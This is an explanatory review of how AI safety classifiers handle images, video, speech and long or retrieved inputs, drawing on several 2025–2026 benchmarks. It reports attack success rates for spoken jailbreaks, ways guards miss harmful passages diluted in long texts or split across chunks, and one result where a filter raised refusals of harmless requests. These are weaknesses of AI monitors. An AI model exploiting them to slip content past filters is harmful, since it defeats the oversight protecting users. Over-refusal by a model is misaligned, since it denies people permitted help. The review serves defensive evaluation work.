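Some developers instead train a single guard for text, images, video and sound. OmniGuard (Zhu, Wen and colleagues) and GuardReasoner-Omni (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) both start from Qwen2.5-Omni, an Alibaba model that accepts all four. Each comes in versions with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

OmniGuard was trained on more than 210,000 samples with safety labels. A "teacher" model for each medium received each sample with its correct label and wrote an explanation of the label. gpt-oss-120b did this for text, a large Qwen model for images and video, and Kimi-Audio for sound. OmniGuard then learned to produce the label, the category of harm and the explanation. Compared with training on labels alone, adding explanations raised the average F1 by only 0.01 to 0.02 in each medium. The explanations seem to have mattered more for combinations of media.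 On three tests of such combinations, training on labels alone made the underlying Qwen model less accurate on two, while training with explanations made it more accurate on all three.

Zhu, Wen and colleagues also left one medium at a time out of training. F1 on images fell from 0.78 to 0.77, and on video from 0.79 to 0.77. A guard can therefore apply much of what it learned from one medium to another, at least when the base model already understands both. (The paper's average F1 scores for this experiment don't match its individual results, but the drop is small either way.)

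GuardReasoner-Omni's training has an extra stage. After learning from 181,000 samples with reasoning written by teacher models, the guard answers each training question several times. The researchers keep the questions it gets right only some of the time, since those lie near the limit of its ability. They then train it by reinforcement learning, with this reward for each answer:

reward = format × (accuracy − length penalty)

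"Format" is 1 if software can parse the answer and 0 otherwise. "Accuracy" gives half a point for correctly labelling the user's prompt and half for correctly labelling the assistant's reply. The length penalty applies only when both labels are right, so training doesn't reward the guard for shortening its reasoning on cases it still gets wrong. This stage shortened the 7B model's answers from 280 to 177 tokens and slightly improved its scores.

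The 7B model averages 0.92 on image prompts, although four of the five image tests come from datasets that also supplied training data. It scores only 0.71 when judging an assistant's replies to questions about images. On SafeSora, which pairs text with video, it scores 0.58, compared with 0.72 for OmniGuard's 7B model. Both models score lowest on MuTox, a test of toxic speech, at between 0.42 and 0.45. Zhu, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their data contains few complex combinations of media.

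### Omni-UBench

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-UBench*, tested both guards independently. Their benchmark has 183,977 samples from 37 sources, in text, images, audio, video and combinations of these. About 78% are unsafe, and more than half are deliberate attempts to get past a safety system. The researchers report three scores out of 100:

- **Safety:** how well the guard detects ordinary harmful requests and disguised ones.
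- **Usefulness (the paper calls it "utility"):** how often it correctly passes ordinary questions.
- **Reliability:** 100 minus the false-alarm rate, in percent, on two special tests. One pairs harmless pictures, sound or video with wording typical of attacks. The other replaces the content of unsafe items with blanks or silence, so that nothing harmful is left to detect.

The last two columns below give percentages for pictures. "Combinations caught" comes from SIUO, a set of pictures and messages that are safe separately but unsafe together. "Harmless flagged" comes from the test that pairs harmless pictures with suspicious wording.

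| System | Safety | Usefulness | Reliability | Combinations caught | Harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 85.3 | 98.5 | 92.5 | 58 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.6 | 93.0 | 81.5 | 71 | 37 |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B | 73.5 | 94.0 | 88.6 | 37 | 25 |
| The same, trained as a guard | 87.2 | 95.0 | 76.2 | 49 | 47 |
| OmniGuard 7B | 67.1 | 97.0 | 97.7 | 8 | 3 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | 85.2 | 73.5 | 74.8 | 73 | 74 |
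| MultiGuard | 83.5 | 96.3 | 26.4 | 51 | 84 |

MiMo-V2.5, a general model from Xiaomi with no special guard training, has the best overall balance. MultiGuard has a respectable safety score but poor reliability. It flagged 79% of the items whose picture the researchers had replaced with a blank, so many of its correct verdicts cannot have depended on the picture.

In the last two columns, models that catch more harmful combinations also tend to flag more harmless pictures. GuardReasoner-Omni caught the most harmful combinations, but it flagged an equally large share of the harmless pictures and 21% of ordinary questions about images. OmniGuard rarely flagged either, and it missed 92% of combinations like the rooftop example its developers used to explain the problem. Training Qwen3-Omni as a guard raised detection by 12 points and false alarms by 22. Gemini and MiMo distinguish harmful combinations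 from harmless pictures better than the specialized guards do, but still poorly. SIUO has only 150 items, so differences of a few points mean little.

Adding more media does not by itself make harm harder to detect. On average, the models caught 86% of unsafe text, 89% of unsafe images, 83% of unsafe text with images, and 89% to 93% of unsafe content combining three media. On SIUO, where neither the image nor the text is harmful alone, the average was 39%. The gap probably arises because most combined tests still contain one plainly harmful part, which a guard can detect without considering how the parts relate. Separate filters for pictures and messages would therefore do reasonably well on most of these tests but provide almost no protection against harm that only the combination reveals.

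OmniGuard's 7B version caught 86% of unsafe text and 93% of unsafe images, but only 44% of unsafe pairs of text and image. Its training data included such pairs, so this weakness is hard to explain.

Video on its own was by far the hardest medium, with an average recall of 42%, or about 31% without MultiGuard and the smallest Qwen model, which flag almost everything. GuardReasoner-Omni 7B caught 8% and OmniGuard 7B caught 26% (the paper's text swaps these two figures). Both had trained on other video data, and they reached F1 scores of 0.97 and 0.85 on SafeWatch, another video set in the benchmark. Their training therefore seems to carry over poorly to some unfamiliar kinds of video. Recall rose to 76% when text accompanied the video and to 93% when both text and speech did, probably because the words made the harm explicit.

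## Speech and live voice assistants

Speech made harmful videos easier to detect in Omni-UBench, but a voice assistant's filter often has only the sound and must classify it during the conversation. Developers build these filters in two ways. In a cascade, a speech-recognition model transcribes the audio and an ordinary text classifier checks the transcript. Other filters use a model that classifies the audio directly.

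A cascade is easier to build because it works with any existing text guard. A reviewer can also read the transcript to see why the system blocked something. An audio model can take account of how someone spoke, but its developers need recordings labelled for safety, which are expensive to collect.

### What a transcript leaves out

A transcript records the words in a conversation but leaves out almost everything else. Without the tone, a reader may not be able to tell whether a sentence is a joke or a threat. The transcript also leaves out how old the speaker sounds, and a sexual remark is more serious if the speaker is a child. Sounds such as gunfire and screams are lost because they contain no words, and the text doesn't show when someone is imitating a politician's voice.

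In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) tested how much this loss matters. They took 100 harmless synthetic English dialogues and had GPT-4o replace one turn at a time with an unsafe one, at five levels of severity. A speech synthesizer read the new turn in the original speaker's voice. This produced 24,000 unsafe dialogues. Several models then scored their safety from 0 to 1 using the transcript, the recording or both.

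Sound helped the models judge how serious a remark was. For hate, they put two severity levels in the right order about 71% of the time with both the recording and the transcript, compared with 54% with the transcript alone. But adding sound to the transcript made almost no difference to how well two of the three audio models in the main test detected mild harm. The researchers also scrambled some recordings to destroy the words but keep the rhythm and loudness. Some effects of tone remained, but they helped some models and hurt others.

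A text-only Llama model was the judge most sensitive to mild harm, as long as its transcripts were correct. Ivry and Watanabe measured how far the average safety score dropped for unsafe dialogues, at the severity level where it dropped least. The drop was 0.457 with correct transcripts but only 0.282 with transcripts from the large version of Whisper, OpenAI's open speech-recognition model, although Whisper got just 2% of the words in the unsafe turns wrong. A smaller Whisper model made more than twice as many errors, but the drop was about the same (0.288). The researchers suggest that a few words provide most of the evidence of harm, so which words the recognizer gets wrong matters more than how many.

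### How recognition errors add to the classifier's own

In this invented example, a text filter catches 90% of harmful requests when the transcript is correct and 30% when it is faulty. If e is the share of faulty transcripts, then:

recall = (1 − e) × 0.90 + e × 0.30

When the speech recognizer handles a speaker's accent well, 10% of transcripts are faulty and the filter catches 84% of harmful requests. When it handles the accent badly, 30% are faulty and the filter catches 72%, even though the text classifier is the same.

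In a low-resource language, the classifier is often weaker too. A classifier that caught 60% of harmful requests from correct transcripts and 20% from faulty ones would catch 48% overall if 30% of the transcripts were faulty.

Speech recognition software is usually rated by its word error rate, which makes faulty transcripts sound rarer than they are. In a 12-word request, a 2% word error rate means a 22% chance of at least one wrong word, if errors are independent. At 10%, the chance is 72%. Many of those errors would be harmless, and real errors tend to cluster, so these figures are upper estimates of how often an error affects the filter. They still help explain how a recognizer that gets 98% of words right could weaken a filter so much.

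### AudioGuard

In April 2026, Kang, Fang and Li (2026), in *AudioGuard*, introduced a guard that combines a transcript with direct analysis of the sound. (Kang also led the Poly-Guard tests of code.) They drew up their list of risks from the published rules of more than 20 platforms, including Spotify, Zoom and Discord. It covers four kinds of threat:

- harmful sounds without words, such as gunfire or cries of distress
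- imitations of public figures
- combinations of voice and content, such as a child's voice with sexual remarks
- harmful speech in any of 17 languages

The same risks can arise in what users say to an assistant, in recordings they submit for voice cloning, and in the speech a system produces.

AudioGuard has two parts, which can run in parallel. SoundGuard checks the recording for harmful noises, children's voices, and the voices of more than 6,000 public figures. ContentGuard transcribes the speech with Whisper, then uses TextGuard, a small fine-tuned Gemma model, to sort the text into 15 kinds of harm or "safe". Written rules combine the scores from both parts. For example, a rule could block a recording if its scores for a child's voice and for sexual content both exceed their thresholds. An operator can change the rules without retraining either part.

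The benchmark, AudioSafetyBench, has 13,535 English recordings and machine translations of 1,350 items into each of 16 other languages. The researchers kept an unsafe recording only if ordinary transcript filters had failed to flag it, so the benchmark can't measure how often such filters fail in everyday use. It also includes harmless recordings that sound suspicious, such as sirens in a film.

The table compares AudioGuard with general audio models instructed to act as guards. Figures are percentages of correct answers. The first two columns cover the benchmark's speech recordings. The last column is an average across the benchmark's three parts and four outside tests, where an answer is correct only if it is right about both the sound and the content.

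| System | Content safe or unsafe | Voice identified | Both, average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioGuard | 93.6 | 83.2 | 87.1 |
| Gemini 3 | 93.4 | 35.7 | 74.0 |
| GPT-Audio | 84.6 | 28.9 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 82.4 | 24.5 | 57.5 |
| Gemma 3n | 80.1 | 19.4 | 52.4 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 52.3 | 23.5 | 49.9 |

Gemini 3 judged the spoken content as well as AudioGuard did. Nearly all of AudioGuard's advantage on speech comes from identifying the voice, and that comparison is uneven. The general models had to name the celebrity who was speaking, or answer "Child" or "Unknown Speaker", so a model that follows a sensible privacy rule against naming people from their voices would fail. SoundGuard was trained to recognize public figures. AudioGuard's average lead over Gemini 3 is four points on the four outside tests, compared with 13 points across all seven tests.

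Some of the paper's figures also contradict one another. On recordings made with ElevenLabs speech tools, AudioGuard gets both answers right 89% of the time but the voice alone right only 79%, which is impossible if both scores cover the same recordings. On recordings without speech, Gemini 3 scores 74.9% in one table and 57.3% in another, although both should measure the same thing. The broad result is plausible, since a system trained to detect voices and noises should beat one that isn't, but the exact margins are unreliable.

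Kang and colleagues did not run an existing text guard, such as Llama Guard, on the transcripts. The closest result to a transcript-only test is TextGuard's 93.6% accuracy on content, which suggests that words alone were enough to judge most of the recordings. However, TextGuard had an advantage because it was trained on the benchmark's own categories. If half the speech items are unsafe, as in the full English content set, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate add up to 12.8%, but Kang and colleagues don't report the two rates separately.

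Training TextGuard on imperfect transcripts cut its error rate on the speech recordings from 9.8% to 6.4%. To make the transcripts, the team had a synthesizer read the training texts aloud and Whisper transcribe them, which introduced realistic recognition errors. The developer of any cascade could do the same with little effort.

TextGuard was trained only in English and performs worse in other languages. Its F1 is 0.86 in English, 0.69 in Spanish, 0.58 in Arabic and 0.56 in Hindi. It beats the untrained Gemma model in all 17 languages, but the gap between English and Hindi grew from 0.24 to 0.30 with training. The paper presents this as strong transfer between languages, which seems generous given the Hindi score.

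### The same requests typed and spoken

Assistants learn to refuse harmful requests mostly from text. *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well this carries over to speech by giving 12 voice models 246 harmful requests, both as text and as synthesized speech. GPT-4o judged the answers, and its verdicts agreed closely with human ones. The comparison did not include a separate classifier. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

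| Model | Typed | Spoken |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni | 9.6 | 58.9 |
| VITA-1.0 | 12.6 | 41.5 |
| Spirit LM | 56.1 | 27.2 |
| SpeechGPT | 29.8 | 20.7 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| Average of all 12 | 17.0 | 21.5 |

The average rose modestly, but results varied widely between models. LLaMA-Omni and VITA-1.0 account for the entire rise, and without them the average falls from 18.2% in text to 15.8% in speech. Spirit LM and SpeechGPT seem safer in speech, but Peng and colleagues attribute this to their poor performance with audio. The other eight models hardly changed, with their average rising from 12.1% to 13.7%. So text safety can carry over to speech almost completely, but developers have to test whether it does. All 12 models are old, and the rates are weak evidence about current assistants.

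In LLaMA-Omni's internal representations, harmful and harmless requests formed separate groups when typed but a single group when spoken, which may help explain its failure. In Qwen2-Audio, which also uses Whisper to encode sound, the groups stayed separate in both forms. How developers train a model to connect sound with text therefore probably matters more than which encoder they choose.

Checking the text of each reply with Llama Guard 3 reduced the success rate of plain voice requests from 21.5% to 0.4%, while Azure's filter reduced it to 12.6%. But averaged over plain requests and eight kinds of deliberate attack, Llama Guard reduced the rate only from 53.7% to 35.7%. The best defensive instruction added to the prompt did slightly better, at 34.1%, but made the models less accurate on ordinary questions.

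The researchers filtered only the replies because they could not accurately transcribe some of the altered recordings. An input filter that relies on transcripts would have had the same problem. An output filter doesn't depend on how clearly the user spoke, which is a good reason to have one in a voice system. However, the output filter in this test checked replies without the user's question, and Cunningham and colleagues found that some harmful replies look innocent without it.

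### Accents and synthetic voices

Accent made little difference to the assistants on average. Spoken requests succeeded 22.1% of the time in a synthetic American or British accent, 23.8% in an Australian one and 24.5% in an Indian one. (The American figure differs from the 21.5% above because the paper gives two results for one model.) Spirit LM was an exception, with a success rate of 27% in the American accent and about 40% in each of the others. In languages other than English, the average ranged from 6.5% in Russian to 18.9% in Chinese. Peng and colleagues suspect that the models had too little training in those languages, so the lower rates may reflect poor comprehension more than refusal. But Qwen2-Audio's rate was higher in Portuguese (27.2%) than in English (7.3%).

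These results come mostly from synthetic speech, as do AudioGuard's and those of Ivry and Watanabe. Synthesizers are cheap, and they let researchers change one feature of a voice while keeping the words the same. Peng and colleagues checked their results by having six people record all 246 requests. The average success rate was 21.5%, almost the same as for the synthetic voice. This is decent evidence that synthetic speech can stand in for people reading clearly, but much weaker evidence about people shouting, mumbling or talking in a busy street.

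Ivry and Watanabe also checked whether synthesis affected their scores and found only a small effect. But their original dialogues were synthetic too, so they compared one synthetic voice with another. Synthetic speech is probably easier to transcribe than everyday speech. If so, these studies underestimate the errors of a cascade.

### Checking speech before the user hears it

A voice assistant usually plays its answer while still producing the rest, so if a safety classifier flags the answer partway through, the assistant cannot take back the words the user has already heard. In the same situation, a chat interface can delete the half-finished answer from the screen.

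In OpenAI's Realtime API, which developers use to build live voice assistants, the assistant processes the user's speech directly while a separate model transcribes it. OpenAI warns that the transcript may arrive before or after the response and "should be treated as a rough guide". A filter that waits for the transcript may therefore finish its check after the assistant has started talking, and may have checked different words from the ones the assistant acted on. OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* describes output guardrails that run during the session. Developers can also set how long the transcriber waits before it emits text, from "minimal" to "xhigh". According to OpenAI's *Realtime* reference, a longer wait can make the transcript more accurate but adds delay.

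LiteLLM, software that connects applications to model providers, takes the opposite approach. Its *Realtime API Guardrails* describes a mode that stops the model from responding until a guardrail has checked the transcript of the user's turn. If the guardrail blocks the turn, the user hears a spoken warning instead. This prevents the verdict on a request from arriving after the model has started responding, but every turn has to wait for the transcription and the check.

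For the assistant's own speech, a simple estimate shows what a slow filter costs:

words heard = speaking rate × (checking time − head start)

The head start is how long before playback the filter receives the words. At 150 words a minute, a person hears 2.5 words a second. AudioGuard took 1.4 seconds per recording, so with no head start the user would hear three or four words before the system could stop. Gemini 3 took 3.2 seconds, or eight words. (The comparison isn't quite fair, because AudioGuard ran on a local machine and Gemini's time included the trip over the internet.)

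How much those words matter depends on the harm. Four words are enough for a slur or a sexual remark to a child, but too few to make a long set of dangerous instructions usable.

The system can avoid the problem by holding back each sentence until it has passed the check. A 12-word sentence takes nearly five seconds to say, so a 1.4-second check of the next sentence can finish while the user is still listening, and only the first sentence is delayed. This works if the assistant writes faster than it speaks, which small systems may not manage. *Ottilie* (2026) describes an animated host for live shopping broadcasts. The system checks viewers' messages and everything the host says aloud, including viewers' names. The host's first sentence is ready 8.2 to 8.8 seconds after a request. Generating the reply seems to take most of that time, since limiting the reply's length cut the wait from 15.9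 seconds to 8.2. This wait is tolerable in a sales broadcast but too long for a conversation.

Checking the user's speech is faster without a transcript. In *VoiceSHIELD-Small*, Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues (2026) attached a small classifier to Whisper's audio encoder. It takes 90 to 120 milliseconds on a mid-range graphics card, while they estimate that a cascade, which transcribes the speech before classifying it, takes 250 to 320. In their own test, the classifier missed 7 of 300 malicious recordings and flagged 1 of 647 harmless ones.

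The test was easy, however. Actors recorded the clips in a studio, in English only, and the harmless ones were requests such as setting a timer. Four of the seven misses had background noise, and the one false alarm involved a non-native accent and two people talking at once. Ranjan and colleagues, who work for the voice company Emvo, acknowledge that they did not document which accents the training data covers. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding VoiceSHIELD to ten other voice models raised the average refusal rate for harmless requests from 17.1% to 30.7%.

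A filter can also try to anticipate harm. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes StreamGuard, a text guard that reads the beginning of a reply and predicts whether the likely continuations would be harmful. It intervened in time more often than a comparable guard that flags violations only after they appear, and it missed fewer unsafe replies. Its developers tested it on text, not speech, but even a few words of warning would probably help a filter that runs a second or two behind the voice.

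A filter that reads a voice assistant's text is reliable only if the text matches what the voice says. In *Bug Report*, a user on OpenAI's forum reports that gpt-realtime-2 spoke nonsense that was missing from the logged transcript two or three times in about two weeks of testing. The report is unconfirmed, and nonsense is not dangerous in itself, but a filter that checked only the transcript would have missed it.

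## Long inputs, attachments and retrieved documents

Many safety classifiers catch a harmful passage on its own but miss one inside a long text, even in plain English. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid single passages in neutral text of 256 to 32,768 words. On average, the classifiers they tested caught 73% of the unsafe passages in the shortest texts and 23% in the longest.

### One passage in up to 32,768 words

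The passages come from 17 public safety tests and include both users' prompts and assistants' replies, some harmful and some harmless. The neutral text comes from English Wikipedia. The researchers screened it with several guards and dropped any piece that at least one flagged. They then placed each passage at the beginning, the end or one of three points in between. Each of the eight lengths has 2,200 unsafe items and 1,600 harmless ones.

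Chen and colleagues tested 13 guard models in 15 configurations, because two versions of Qwen3Guard ran in both a strict and a loose setting. The table gives percentages for seven configurations and the average of all 15.

| System | Unsafe caught, 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 | Harmless cleared, 256 words | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 83.7 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 78.6 | 68.9 | 81.1 | 79.9 |
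| PolyGuard | 91.9 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 74.4 | 50.3 | 67.2 | 77.8 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 88.4 | 78.5 | 63.3 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 81.5 | 89.1 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict) | 87.9 | 84.6 | 80.0 | 62.8 | 33.5 | 84.8 | 95.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1 | 37.7 | 25.9 | 15.7 | 14.5 | 92.1 | 98.3 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 55.5 | 25.1 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 7.3 | 92.6 | 98.6 |
| WildGuard | 86.4 | 76.3 | 13.7 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 83.8 | 56.9 |
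| Average of all 15 | 73.1 | 60.8 | 43.8 | 31.2 | 23.0 | 86.7 | 88.0 |

WildGuard caught 1,900 of the 2,200 unsafe items in the shortest texts and 2 of 2,200 in the longest. gpt-oss-safeguard lost only 15 points, most of them in the last doubling of length. We don't know why it lost so few. Reasoning before giving a verdict doesn't explain it alone, because GuardReasoner and an NVIDIA reasoning guard also do this and lost 44 and 63 points, respectively.

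The average share of harmless items that the guards cleared changed by only 1.3 points. The paper reports this change as a fall, but its individual results average out to a rise. Most of the guards became slightly more lenient with harmless text and much more lenient with harmful text, so an operator who watched only for false alarms would miss the problem.

WildGuard cleared far fewer harmless items in the longest texts, which seems to contradict this, but about 40% of its outputs at that length were not usable verdicts, and the researchers counted each of these as an error. In practice, WildGuard stops almost nothing if the operator's software lets text through after an unusable verdict, and if the software blocks that text instead, it also blocks many harmless documents.

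Guards caught the passage more often at the beginning or end of a prompt than in the middle, and the gap was 31 points for prompts of 16,384 words. In a smaller test of six guards with other kinds of filler, the share of unsafe items caught also fell, by 41 points in real chat conversations, 35 in source code and 33 in Chinese Wikipedia.

### Dilution or length

A longer text could defeat a guard because the harmful passage makes up a smaller share of it, which Chen and colleagues call dilution, or because the guard works badly on long inputs whatever they contain. To separate these explanations, the researchers made a second set of texts that were just as long but consisted entirely of copies of the unsafe passage, with nothing harmless to dilute it.

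| Text around the passage | Unsafe caught, 256 words | Unsafe caught, 32,768 words | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral filler | 76.0 | 25.1 | 50.9 |
| Copies of the passage | 85.4 | 67.5 | 17.9 |

The figures in the first row are slightly higher than the averages above because they leave out Qwen3Guard's loose setting. Dilution looks like a larger cause than length, because the copies did much better than the filler. A 100-word passage makes up 39% of a 256-word text but only 0.3% of a 32,768-word one.

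The control isn't perfect, because repeating a passage gives the guard more chances to recognize it and puts copies at the beginning and end, where detection is best. It may therefore understate how much length alone harms the detection of a single passage. Technical limits also contribute to the 17.9-point drop. The researchers name limited context windows as one likely cause, and 32,768 English words come to roughly 40,000 tokens.

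### From attention to the verdict

The researchers examined six of the guards internally to find out how dilution changes a verdict. A guard of this kind computes its verdict at the last token of the input. At that point, the model draws on all the earlier tokens but gives each a different weight, called attention, and the weights add up to 1. The failure then develops in three steps:

1. As the neutral text grows, it takes up more of the attention. From the shortest to the longest texts, the share that went to the harmful passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, depending on the guard.
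2. With less weight on the harmful passage, the model's score for "unsafe" falls relative to its score for "safe". The difference between the two is the margin.
3. When the margin drops below zero, the verdict changes to "safe".

A simplified formula shows why attention fades even when a model clearly favours the harmful words. If the passage has n tokens, each with w times the weight of a filler token, and there are m filler tokens, then:

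attention on the passage = n × w / (n × w + m)

In an invented example, a harmful passage has 100 tokens, each with 50 times the weight of a filler token. With 156 filler tokens, the passage gets 97% of the attention. With 32,668, it gets 13%, even though each harmful token still has 50 times the weight of a filler token.

The repeated passages support this account. They had no filler competing for attention, and neither attention nor the margin showed a general decline across the six guards. Attention, margin and detection also rose and fell together across guards and lengths, even after the researchers corrected for length. That correlation doesn't prove that one causes the next, so the researchers also intervened directly.

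The researchers first hid all the filler from the guards, leaving only the harmful passage and the standard instructions. In texts of 8,192 words or more, detection rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they hid the passage instead and left an equal amount of filler, detection fell to 24.0%. The paper concludes that the first result comes from keeping the evidence rather than from shortening the text. But the comparison can't establish that, because the second version had no harmful passage left to detect. The repeated passages are better evidence for that conclusion. Since the guards called nearly a quarter of the texts unsafe even with the harmful passage hidden, some of their apparent successes on long texts are probably luck.

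The other intervention targeted attention heads, the units in a model that each assign their own attention weights. The top 5% of heads supplied between 28% and 52% of all the attention the passage received. When the researchers multiplied the attention that selected heads gave the passage by eight, detection rose by 6.4 points, while the same change to randomly chosen heads did not help. This is good evidence that the selected heads contribute to the verdict, but the gain is small compared with the drop in detection caused by long texts.

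### Reading in pieces

If dilution is the problem, splitting the text and checking each piece separately should help. Chen and colleagues cut each text into equal-length chunks and counted the text as unsafe if the guard flagged any chunk. The table shows the average result for six guards on texts of 32,768 words. The shares of unsafe texts caught with chunking are estimates calculated from the published F1 scores and false-alarm rates.

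| How the guard read the text | Pieces | Unsafe caught | Harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 1 | 29% | 16% |
| Chunks of 512 words | 64 | about 79% | 35% |
| Chunks of 256 words | 128 | about 85% | 45% |
| Chunks of 128 words | 256 | about 90% | 58% |
| Chunks of 64 words | 512 | about 95% | 75% |

Chunking restores most of the lost detection, but false alarms rise steeply because every chunk is another chance to make one. If a guard wrongly flags a share f of harmless windows, and its errors are independent, the share of harmless documents it flags across N windows is:

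document false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − f)^N

If a guard checks a harmless document in 60 windows, and each window has an independent 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45%. To keep the false-alarm rate for the whole document at 1%, the guard could wrongly flag only about one harmless window in 6,000.

Errors within a document are not independent. A medical report that triggers a false alarm on one page will probably trigger another on the next, so the errors concentrate in fewer documents, and the true share of documents with a false alarm is lower than the formula gives. However, the filler in this test was unusually clean because several guards had already cleared it. False alarms still rose with the number of chunks, and ordinary documents about crime, medicine or war would probably cause more.

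Head sharpening works without splitting the text. It makes a small set of attention heads concentrate more strongly on the tokens they already weight most, so there is no need to locate the harmful passage first. In the invented example above, a typical setting would square the weight of each harmful token, from 50 to 2,500, and raise the passage's share of attention in the long text from 13% to 88%.

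The gain in practice is much smaller. The next table compares the two methods, again averaged over six guards but now across all lengths. The researchers chose the best settings for each method by length and by whether the text was a prompt or a reply. The remedy applies only if the guard finds nothing on a normal first reading, so it can add flags but never remove them.

| | No remedy | Chunks | Sharpened heads |
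|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 64.9 | 82.0 | 76.4 |
| Harmless flagged | 16.9% | 29.4% | 21.9% |
| Tokens processed for the longest texts | 1 | 2.9 times as many | 1.8 times as many |

A filter that flagged everything would score 73 on this test, so the F1 scores make both methods look better than they are. Chunking can also be used with any guard, while sharpening needs access to the model's internals, which only open-weight guards allow. The gain from chunking depends on the guard. Averaged over five long-text tests, it raised an NVIDIA guard's scores by 40 points but did not improve PolyGuard's.

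### Overlapping windows

Fixed chunks can cut a harmful passage in two, leaving half in each. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an open guard for users' prompts, uses overlapping windows instead. Each window starts a fixed number of tokens, called the stride, after the previous one, and one unsafe window is enough to flag the input. With a window of 1,024 tokens and a stride of 512, any passage of up to 512 tokens fits completely inside at least one window. The number of windows for a text of L tokens, with window W and stride S, is:

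N = (L − W) / S + 1, rounded up

A 10,000-token document needs 19 such windows, and one of about 31,000 tokens needs 60. With a window of 4,096 tokens and a stride of 2,048, the 10,000-token document needs only four. But HaloGuard's developers trained it on inputs of at most 1,200 tokens, so the larger window could bring back some of the dilution that splitting the document is meant to prevent.

False alarms also remain a problem. On short English tests, the smaller HaloGuard model wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts. If that rate applied independently to each of 60 windows in a document, the model would flag 93% of harmless documents. The real figure should be lower, because ordinary text is presumably easier than those test prompts and neighbouring windows share half their content. An operator would still need a much stricter threshold for flagging each window than for flagging a single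 message.

HaloGuard's developers recommend the windows mainly for checks that run in the background, because reading every window takes too long for a live conversation. A background check can identify abuse afterwards but can't stop the assistant's answer. For live traffic, the simplest alternative is truncation, which cuts off the beginning or end of the text so that the guard can read the rest. This is fast, but the part that was cut off isn't checked.

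A classifier that reads a long text in chunks or overlapping windows can miss harm that is spread across the text. Suppose someone writes early in a long conversation that they no longer want to live, and many pages later asks how much of a medicine is safe to take. A window that contains only the later question gives the classifier no reason to flag it. Overlap helps only when the two messages are close enough to fit in one window.

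*HaloGuard 1.0* claims that its windows catch harm spread across a text, but they can do so only if at least one window looks unsafe by itself. A larger window covers more of the context but dilutes each passage more, so no window size solves both problems. LongGuard can't measure this weakness because each of its unsafe texts contains a single continuous unsafe passage or copies of one. A system could also check a summary of the whole text, but *HaloGuard 1.0* notes that the summary might leave out the detail that matters.

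### Detectors built for long inputs

Another approach is to build a detector that handles long text in one reading. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), using probes, the kind of classifier Anthropic uses for first-stage screening. They found that their probes, which detect requests for help with cyberattacks, did not work reliably on long prompts when trained on short ones.

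A basic probe scores every token and averages the scores, so harmless text can dilute the score of a harmful passage. Suppose 100 harmful tokens score +4 each, all other tokens score −1, and the probe flags any prompt that averages above zero. It would flag a 300-token prompt containing those harmful tokens, which averages +0.67, but miss a 40,000-token prompt containing them, which averages −0.99.

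Kramár and colleagues replaced the average with a maximum. One design uses the highest-scoring tokens, and another averages the scores over every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. Filler can't pull down a maximum, and the new designs were more accurate on long prompts. But a longer text has more tokens that could score high by accident, a weakness that chunking shares. They add that a better design is not enough without varied training data. They left long prompts out of training because including them would have raised the cost more than tenfold.

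The software company ServiceNow trained its guard, AprielGuard, on texts of up to 32,000 tokens. In *AprielGuard* (2025), Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues tested it on 282 long items, including incident reports, conversations with many turns, and prompts with retrieved documents. They started with harmless texts of at least 8,000 tokens and inserted harmful statements or manipulative instructions at various points, for example in a comment thread or a metadata field. These texts are closer to what a company's assistant would receive than a Wikipedia article with a passage inserted.

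| AprielGuard on long texts | Unsafe content missed | False alarms | Manipulation attempts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 4% | 1% | 2% | 11% |
| With written reasoning | 22% | 0% | 6% | 10% |

The verdict-only results are far better than those of most guards in LongGuard, which suggests that training on long text helps. But the evidence is weak because the same team built the guard and the test, and reported no other guard's results on these items. The test also has no short versions of the items, so we can't tell how much worse AprielGuard performs as texts get longer.

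Prompting the guard to give its reasoning raised its miss rate for unsafe content from 4% to 22%. If half the 282 items are unsafe, as the paper's description implies, the guard missed about 31 with reasoning and six without. Kasundra and colleagues describe the performance with reasoning as strong, but using reasoning would be a poor choice for an operator mainly concerned with missing harmful content.

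### How attached and retrieved text reaches the filter

In all these tests, the classifier receives the whole text, which isn't always the case with an attached file. The application has to extract the file's text and pass it to the classifier as well as to the assistant. A scanned page has no text to extract until other software transcribes it, and a data file may hold only a protein sequence, as in the biology tests.

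Retrieved documents often bypass the filter too. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system searches a collection for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the assistant's prompt. Operators can choose whether to give the classifier these documents along with the question and answer. If they don't, the classifier can't detect harmful content in the documents. HaloGuard's developers note that a harmless prompt can become unsafe when combined with a retrieved document, and that their guard doesn't check such documents.

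Including retrieved documents makes the verdicts less stable. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guards on 6,795 harmful questions, giving them each question once alone and once with five harmless Wikipedia passages on related subjects. The passages should not have affected the verdicts, but 10.9% of verdicts changed on average. The rate ranged from 3% to 24% across the guards and was highest for Llama Guard 4. In 72% of the changes, the guard flagged the question when it appeared alone but passed it when the passages were included.

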